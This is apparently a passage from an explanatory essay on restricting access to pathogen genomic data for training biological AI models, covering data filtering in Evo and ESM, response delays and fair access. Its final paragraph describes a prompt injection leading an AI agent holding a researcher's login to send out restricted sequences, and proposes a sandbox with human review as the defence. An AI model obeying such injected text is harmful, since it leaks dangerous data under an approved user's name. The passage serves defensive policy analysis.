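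The best argument for restricting data is that excluding it from training seems to work. The developers of Evo and ESM, two families of biological models, excluded data such as the DNA of viruses that infect humans. According to The Cognitive Revolution, this sharply reduced the models' performance on dangerous tasks and left their desirable abilities intact. O'Brien and colleagues got a similar result when they filtered the training text of language models.

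Dangerous and desirable abilities overlap, because a model that cannot predict how a human virus behaves is also less useful for designing a vaccine against it. The missing ability can also return. After further training on viruses that infect humans, one such model became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This weakens the case for relying on a filtered model alone but strengthens the case for controlling the data, since retraining requires that data. Genomes that are already public cannot be recalled, so restrictions would be most effective for data that nobody has released yet. NTI's Jaime Yassif also stresses the very large datasets expected in the coming years, and considers it an open question whether the limits should cover only human pathogens or a broader set.

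Researchers worry most about delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia author who finds both proposals compelling, examines how the data levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. If cases double every three days, a week's wait for approval means about five times as many cases by the time the work begins. A system could avoid much of that delay by approving laboratories in advance, or by moving data to a lower level in an emergency. However, advance approval favours well-known institutions, and a scientist in a poorer country, possibly the one nearest the outbreak, may find it harder to qualify. NTI therefore wants to balance security against fair access for legitimate researchers.

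Neither the evidence from Evo and ESM nor the 1% estimate shows how much the restrictions would improve safety. The experiments measured what models can predict, but a person who wanted to build a pathogen would still need materials and laboratory skill. The estimate counts data, but the harm to science depends on how often researchers need the restricted data. People who study dangerous viruses could find that most of the data they use is restricted.

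Restricted databases check a person's identity and purpose, but that person may then give the login to an AI agent. If the agent can read the open web, a prompt injection could make it send out restricted sequences under the approved user's name. One-way delivery would suit this case. The database's owner could place the approved records in a sandbox with no outbound channel, and a person could review the results before they leave.
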